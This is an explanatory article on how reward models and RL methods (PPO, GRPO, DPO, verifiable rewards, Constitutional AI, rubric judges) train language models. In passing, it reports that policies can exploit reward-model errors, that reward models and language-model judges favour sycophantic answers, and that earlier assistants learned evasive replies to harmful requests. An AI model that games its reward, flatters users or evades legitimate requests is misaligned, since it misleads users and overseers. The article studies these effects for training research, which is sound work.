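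Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, which was a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by the Allen Institute. The policy improved much less when the reward model came from a different starting model, even a closely related one. Reward models built on Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, for example, worked poorly. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but "not sufficient", and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model.

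*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results when the models were used for training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites experiments in which equally accurate reward models produced very different policies. One reason may be that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides a weak training signal.

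Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark reliably predicts training results, but their evidence is weak. The benchmark's rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37 across only six reward models, which could easily be due to chance. The two older benchmarks they tested had lower correlations.

How accurate a reward model must be for training also depends on the task. *OSReward* (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It reports that developers commonly want about 90% accuracy, and the best judge in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. InstructGPT's reward model was useful at around 70%, but its labelers often disagreed with one another, whereas a computer task usually has a clear outcome.

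### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The reward models described so far are outcome reward models, which give one score to a finished answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total process reward as a sum:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x,s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* stands for the steps, and *n* is the number of steps. Each step's score *r* depends on the prompt and the reasoning up to that point. In mathematics and coding, an "outcome reward" often comes from a simple check of the final answer, without a reward model.

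Step scores can reveal a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. A reward based only on the answer encourages the mistake, while a good process reward model gives that step a low score. When a long solution fails, step scores also show where it went wrong.

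Labels for the steps are hard to get. People can write them, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but this is slow and expensive. Software can also estimate a step's label by having a model continue from that step many times. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the correct answer, the step gets 0.75. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can misjudge a step. For instance, the model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

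Fan and colleagues use no step labels. Their model, which has 4 billion weights, reads a solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only this last prediction, but the model also learns to check the steps carefully because doing so helps it predict the outcome. They needed only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes and report strong results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning.

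Process reward models can also cause problems in training. They are trained networks and can be wrong, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, while a reliable check of the final answer is hard to cheat. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding individual steps can make training less stable and lead to needlessly long reasoning.

### Measured biases

Reward models often give high scores for features that have little to do with quality. This does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the policy learns to produce whatever raises the score. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon, therefore puts the stage that uses a preference reward last.

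*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the two differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

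The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and the one with a list 89.5% of the time. People also preferred lists, so the models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of those cases. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time.

In tests of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, people and reward models each chose the flattering answer about half the time, although they often chose different answers for individual pairs. The language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing a scalar reward model with a language model judge could make this bias worse.

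Part of the cause is the training data. All four reward models learned from an earlier Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, when only one answer had a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have exaggerated.

The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the biased answer was marked as worse. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on the original RewardBench stayed about the same. The reduction is modest, and the nearly unchanged scores suggest that an ordinary benchmark can miss these faults.

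Better data may help more. RM-Bench, which tests content separately from style, includes hard cases in which style favors the worse answer. The older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 49.3% of these right, about the same as guessing. A reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), trained on similar data, got 42.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Llama model but trained on 26 million checked pairs, got 86.5%. It still did better, at 95.0%, when style wasn't misleading.

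## How does reward change the model's weights?

The reward model scores an answer after the policy has finished writing it. Reinforcement learning then uses that score to adjust the policy's weights, which makes similar answers more or less likely in future.

### One training step

1. The software picks a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt, and the software records the probability of every token.
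3. A reward model or another check scores each answer.
4. The software turns the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse an answer did than expected.
5. The software adjusts the weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative advantages become less probable.

The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and updated the weights once per group. The whole run of 256,000 answers therefore took 500 batches and about 4,000 updates.

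Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the last step to one expression:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *π_θ* is the policy, *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *A_t* is its advantage. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights to make the token more probable. Doubling the advantage doubles the change, and a negative advantage reverses it.

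Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same gradient with the multiplier fixed at 1. In reinforcement learning the multiplier can be negative, so the model also learns from bad answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, compares training methods by where their text comes from and what multiplies the gradient.

The effect of training can depend on which version of the model generated the text. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on correct answers sampled either from the fixed starting model or from the model as it changed during training. The two versions performed about equally well at first, but the one trained on answers from the changing model later scored clearly higher on two mathematics benchmarks.

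The software uses advantages because raw scores give a noisy signal. If every answer scored between 5 and 6, raw scores would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 gives answers that score below it a negative multiplier. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less erratic.

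### The four networks of PPO

Of the four networks that PPO runs in classic RLHF, two change during training and two stay frozen:

| Network | Role in a training step | Weights during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Updated |
| Reference model | Gives its own probabilities for the same tokens, for the KL penalty | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Frozen |
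| Value model | Predicts the reward from the text so far | Updated |

The value model can start from the reward model, as it did for InstructGPT, because both output a single number for a text.

### The objective and its optimum

The objective that training maximizes is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

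The first term is the average reward *r* over the policy's answers to prompt *x*. The second is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a number β that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as:

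$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e*^(reward/β), then divides by *Z*, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better answer gets 0.5 × *e*², or 3.69, and the other gets 0.5 × *e*⁰, or 0.5. Dividing each value by their sum, 4.19, raises the better answer's probability to 88% and lowers the other's to 12%.

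| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% and 12% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Always giving the better answer earns more reward, but the extra penalty outweighs the gain. The model would give the better answer only 73% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1.

The result also depends heavily on the reference model. If the better answer had started at 0.1% instead of 50%, the same reward and β of 0.5 would have raised it only to about 0.7%. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing, because dividing by *Z* cancels it. This suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

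Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. They cite earlier work on translation, summaries and stories in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They view training with the penalty as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as evidence that updates them.

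Real training may never reach the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At the optimum for that value, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. OpenAI's 4,000 updates probably left the model far short of that optimum, so the length of the run and the size of each update must also have limited the drift.

### How PPO limits each update

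Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) for tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so they wanted to update the policy several times on the same batch. After the first update, however, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated updates can change the weights far too much.

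PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. It then maximizes:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. OpenAI set ε to 0.2 for InstructGPT. At that value, a token that had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 60%. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing below 40%. Taking the minimum still allows corrections, so if other updates have pushed a token with a positive advantage down to 30%, PPO pushes it back up.

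Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. With no limit, it was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. These policies were tiny networks, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models.

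In RLHF, clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, which may be only a few updates old, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run. A policy can stay within the clipping limit in every batch and still end up very far from where it started.

### The value model

In PPO, the baseline comes from the value model, which predicts the final reward at each token. Suppose it predicts 0.4 before a certain token and 0.7 after it. The token seems to have improved the answer, so this step adds 0.3 to the token's advantage. If the next token introduces a mistake and the prediction drops to 0.2, that step subtracts 0.5 from the next token's advantage. A token's advantage usually also includes the changes at later tokens, often with decreasing weight. Training adjusts the value model to reduce the squared difference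 between its predictions and estimates based on the rewards that followed.

Using a value model gives different tokens in one answer different advantages, but the value model is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). InstructGPT's largest version was an exception. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model normally scores only the finished answer.

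### GRPO and group averages

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of answers, and the standard deviation (std) measures how widely their rewards vary. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other two.

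| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.01 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A rare success gets a large advantage. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a good step in a failed answer becomes less probable along with the mistake. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, which lets the advantage vary within an answer.

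DeepSeek first used GRPO on a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The model generated 64 answers to each of about 144,000 training questions, and a reward model scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. GRPO is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then combining the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation.

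Later recipes changed parts of the formula, partly because dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial difference in reward as much weight as the difference between right and wrong (see the third row of the table). *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out this division. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 then give advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The recipe also discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

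The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Training therefore penalizes each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as in a 100-token one, so it does less to discourage long wrong answers. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards longer answers. Olmo 3's recipe avoids the problem by averaging over all the tokens in the batch.

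### What passes from the reward to the policy

In PPO and GRPO, the reward model's score only scales the update to the policy's weights. The policy's input need not include the score, either during training or afterwards, and the policy receives no explanation of why an answer scored well. The update uses the gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities, so the software does not need to compute gradients through the reward model.

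If a reward model, a person and a test program gave the same scores to the same answers, they would therefore change the policy's weights in exactly the same way. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes the same point about the objective, which has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or checks of correctness.

Training does not copy any of the reward model's weights into the policy. This is clear in InstructGPT, where OpenAI used one reward model to train policies of three sizes. OpenAI did copy the reward model's weights to create the value model, but the value model is a separate network that only helps to calculate advantages.

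Through thousands of small updates, the policy can still pick up the reward model's biases, such as a preference for long answers. This does not necessarily mean that the policy represents the reward model internally.

### Training without the KL penalty

Several recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model. *Olmo 3* calls this common practice and omits the penalty because doing so lets the policy change more freely and did not make training unstable or lead the policy to exploit the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the two H100 chips available did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty and found no noticeable difference.

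Whether training needs a penalty for drifting from the reference model probably depends on the type of reward. OpenAI added this penalty to InstructGPT to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and this danger is smaller when a program checks the answer. PPO uses four networks, but a developer needs only the policy if a program replaces the reward model, GRPO removes the need for a value model, and dropping the penalty removes the need for a reference model.

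Other recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a newer copy of the policy, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes. This lets the policy move a long way over the whole run, but only a limited distance between replacements. The original GRPO paper included a version of this.

The evidence on whether the penalty keeps training stable is mixed. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO on number puzzles collapsed to zero reward after about 900 steps despite a weak penalty (β = 0.001). The researchers suggest that the penalty limits average drift but does not block the individual updates that cause the collapse. They did not test a stronger penalty with GRPO, though a stronger penalty did stabilize a related method.

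By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reported that GRPO collapsed without a penalty in small experiments where the reward came only at the end of a task. The policies started from random weights, and the penalty measured drift from the version that generated the current batch, so the result is better evidence about limiting each update than about staying close to a pretrained model.

Dropping the penalty can also make a model lose abilities it had before, because the objective no longer includes the original model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested how well the penalty protects against this. In coding, where the base model could already solve almost every problem within 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability. In mathematics, the penalty worked less well than replay, which brings earlier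 successes back into training, and the policy also learned less.

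## Can the pipeline do without a separately trained reward model?

For many tasks, the pipeline can do without a separately trained reward model. Developers commonly leave it out in one of three ways, but each still requires some information about which answers are good.

| Approach | Where the training signal comes from | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Stored comparisons of answers | Preference pairs, someone or something to label them, and a reference model |
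| Verifiable rewards | A program that checks the answer | Prompts with known answers or tests, and a policy that sometimes succeeds |
| A language model as judge | A written judgement | A capable model, criteria for it to apply, and often some human labels |

### How DPO removes the reward model

In classic RLHF, people's comparisons train a reward model, and its scores then train the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. They start from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e*^(reward/β) and divides by *Z*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

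$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Given a policy, this formula produces the reward for which that policy would be best. Developers normally work in the other direction, starting with a reward and looking for the best policy.

*Z* is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. However, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same *Z* term, so it cancels. With the policy being trained in place of the best policy, what remains of each reward is β times the answer's log-ratio:

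$$d_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the loss gives:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y_w)-d_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with the scores replaced by the log-ratios multiplied by β. As before, *y_w* is the chosen answer and *y_l* is the rejected one. The software only has to calculate how probable two stored answers are, so training needs no rollouts, reward model or value model.

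For example, if the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. Multiplying the log-ratios by a β of 0.1 gives 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability of 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

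| Log-ratio, chosen answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin the model's text.

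The third row shows a weakness of the method. The chosen answer has become less probable than it was at the start, but the loss is the same as in the second row because the rejected answer's probability has fallen further. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while moving probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

### The implicit reward

β log(π_θ/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this expression can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, which makes no difference, as with ordinary reward models.

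"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The subtitle refers to an implicit reward, which a developer can calculate by running both the policy and the reference model on the same answer and comparing the two probabilities. DPO does not add a second output to the network for this reward, and the model does not report it when a user asks how good its answer is. A developer can use the reward to score new answers, but few have a reason to do so once the policy is finished.

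### What DPO still needs

DPO needs a reference model, but that model does not have to be in memory during training. The stored answers never change, so the reference model has to process them only once. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that saving the reference model's log-probabilities in advance reduced memory use and barely changed the training loss.

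The answers should ideally come from the reference model, but public datasets often contain answers from other models. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference.

Someone or something also has to decide which answer is better, so the pipeline may still use a judge or a reward model at an earlier point. In *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes an agent for research tasks, a language model scored several attempts at each task for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The language model's scores, rather than human comparisons, therefore determined what the agent learned.

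### How DPO compares with PPO

DPO is simple and takes little compute. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were similar or slightly lower, so the team chose DPO for learning from preferences. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method of this kind.

A more controlled comparison favors PPO slightly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, starting from the same model with 13 billion weights. For each dataset, it trained one version with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO had the higher average across 11 benchmarks every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7.

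| Skill | PPO's score minus DPO's |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training.

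This comparison changes two things at once. PPO uses a reward model, and it also trains on fresh answers from the current policy, while DPO normally trains on old ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varying how often the latest version of the policy replaced the model that wrote the answers.

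| Training method | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| DPO on answers from the starting model | 53.7 | 38.3 |
| DPO, answering model replaced every 10 updates | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| DPO, answering model replaced every update | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 |

The win rate here measures how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to ordinary requests, adjusted for length. DPO did about as well as GRPO when trained on newly generated answers, so its usual disadvantage seems to come mainly from old data and much less from its loss function. In the mathematics runs, replacing the model that generated the answers only once every 100 updates was enough.

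However, newly generated answers must be labeled. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to label the mathematics answers, but for ordinary requests they used Athene-RM-8B, a reward model with 8 billion weights, and paired the answer it scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The version of DPO that performs best on open-ended tasks therefore loses much of DPO's appeal, because it needs both rollouts and something to score them.

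### Rewards from a program

In some tasks a program can decide whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks, and defines the reward as:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The team set α to 10. The rest of the objective is the same as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, with *v* in place of the reward model's score. Earlier work had trained models this way for mathematics alone, and Tülu 3 made the method one stage in training a general assistant.

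The training set had 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, for which the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The rest were requests with a constraint a program can check, such as a required format, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. An answer that reached the length limit before finishing received a reward of −10, which encouraged the model to finish its answers.

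This stage improved the smallest model, which has 8 billion weights, on the skills the stage targeted. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. Training on checkable tasks does not automatically improve other skills. The average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

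Tülu 3 also kept a reward model. PPO needs a value model during training, and Tülu 3 got the best results when it initialized the value model from a trained reward model. In this setup, the reward model supplied starting weights but no scores. When Tülu 3 added the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, results became noisier and GSM8K performance was worse.

A correct check also doesn't prevent every kind of overtraining. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually dropped, even though there was no reward model to exploit.

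The checking program can be wrong. A correct answer may appear as 2/4, 1/2 or 0.5, so Lanchantin and colleagues used software that recognizes equivalent forms. They also removed proofs, which are hard to check by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. When the Tülu 3 team tested models on MATH, extracting the final answer more flexibly sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. A reward based on the stricter method would have penalized correct answers for their formatting.

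### Mellum 2: a developer's reason for leaving it out

The software company JetBrains built Mellum 2, an open model for programming, without training a reward model. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that every prompt in their reinforcement learning data has a clear correctness check, so they avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

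Each training run used about 260,000 prompts, and the checks varied with the task. For some coding tasks, the reward was the fraction of tests the program passed. For structured output, software checked that the answer had the required fields. One set of tasks simulated an office assistant with access to a calendar, email and customer records. For these tasks, the checker repeated the model's actions and compared the resulting state of the records with the correct one.

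The system also gave a zero to any answer that was impossible to score. If the checking service was temporarily down, the system tried again instead, so the model was not penalized for the outage.

The same report lists a language model judge among the checking services, for grading free-form answers. The claim that every prompt has a programmatic check is therefore somewhat too strong, unless a program that calls another model counts as one. JetBrains clearly avoided training a new network on preferences.

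This approach suits a coding model because much of its work can be tested. Qualities such as tone or tact have to be trained another way. JetBrains, for example, addressed safety by including refusals and safe answers in the supervised fine-tuning examples.

### Constitutional AI: a language model labels, a preference model scores

A language model can also replace the people who compare answers. Anthropic tried this when it wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model roughly ten short principles, which they called a constitution, and used these principles in two stages.

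The first stage produced examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticize its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommended an app. The model then criticized this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and rewrote it to advise against getting into the wifi. The researchers repeated the cycle several times with randomly chosen principles and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

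In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model then received a principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question, and picked the better answer. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then used the preference model's scores as the reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

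Constitutional AI removed human labels for harm but kept a separately trained reward model. One advantage is that the large judge model has to label each training pair only once. The reward model can then score hundreds of thousands of rollouts, each with a single number.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. Part of this preference came from a change in goals. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the earlier assistants learned to give them. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

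Bai and colleagues also tested the judges directly on 438 comparisons with a known better answer. Large language models, especially when they could reason in writing before choosing, picked the better answer almost as often as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers warned that handing more of the supervision to AI could make decisions harder for people to see, but hoped that written reasoning would help.

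Anthropic still uses a constitution in training. The version in *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, replaces the list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude models should act in certain ways. A language model can use either kind of text to compare answers, so the use of a constitution does not show whether Anthropic still trains a separate preference model.

### Judging with rubrics

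A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" gives a judge little help with a particular request. A rubric lists what a good answer to that request should contain. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric for every training prompt before training began. Each criterion has a weight. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it fully, partly or not at all, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score is the weighted average:

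$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* is its result. Suppose the task is to write a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Describing the fault has weight 3, asking for a repair by a certain date has weight 2, and staying polite has weight 1. A rude letter that describes the fault well and asks for a repair without giving a date scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.67.

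The rubric is written before the policy responds, so all answers to a prompt face the same criteria. These criteria can miss how well an answer works as a whole, so Weng and colleagues also ask the judge for an overall mark out of 10. They use programs to check exact requirements such as length. They needed no human preferences, reference answers or newly trained reward model.

| Scoring method | RewardBench 2, average | RewardBench 2, staying on the subject | RM-Bench |
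|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B alone | 80.0 | 77.7 | 87.5 |
| The same model with rubrics and checks | 85.1 | 82.7 | 91.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 92.8 |

On these benchmarks, the judge with rubrics is about as good as a strong trained reward model. The trained model is much smaller and processes each answer only once, while the judge has to assess the answer against every criterion and then as a whole. Companies also normally train judge models as assistants first, so their judgments may partly reflect human comparisons collected for that earlier training.

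Developers already use rubrics in large training runs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that scores helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers. A reference answer helps when the judge might not produce the correct answer on its own.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

DeepSeek went further and used the policy itself as a reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company stopped using conventional scalar reward models in post-training. Programs and tests still check tasks with clear answers. For other tasks, DeepSeek prepared training data with rubrics, and the policy acts as a generative reward model to evaluate the rollouts.

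The same weights can both answer requests and judge answers because both tasks consist of writing text. To judge, the network takes a request, an answer and a rubric as input and writes a judgement. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judgements, so it trains the network to judge and to answer at the same time.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues failed to make one network work as both policy and reward model, when it had to learn to score answers from a small set of human comparisons. A modern policy can already read a rubric and reason about an answer before this training starts, so it has much less to learn from human labels. DeepSeek reports that a minimal set of varied human annotations was enough.

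The pipeline therefore still relies on human judgement. People may also have helped to write or select the rubrics. The model's judgements need a reward too, and DeepSeek does not explain in this passage how it scores them, but it probably compares them with the human annotations.

The company calls the scoring "highly robust" because the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability. This explanation is plausible but not yet a measured result, since the passage that introduces the method includes no comparison with a scalar reward model or a separate judge.

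### Rufus-Air: a separate reward model for the last stage

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, from September 2026, keeps a scalar reward model for open-ended quality. Instead of training their own, Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model from the series that Liu and colleagues built. Most stages before the last use programs or judges to score results, and answers had grown longer over those stages without becoming much more useful. The final stage was meant to make them concise, helpful and harmless.

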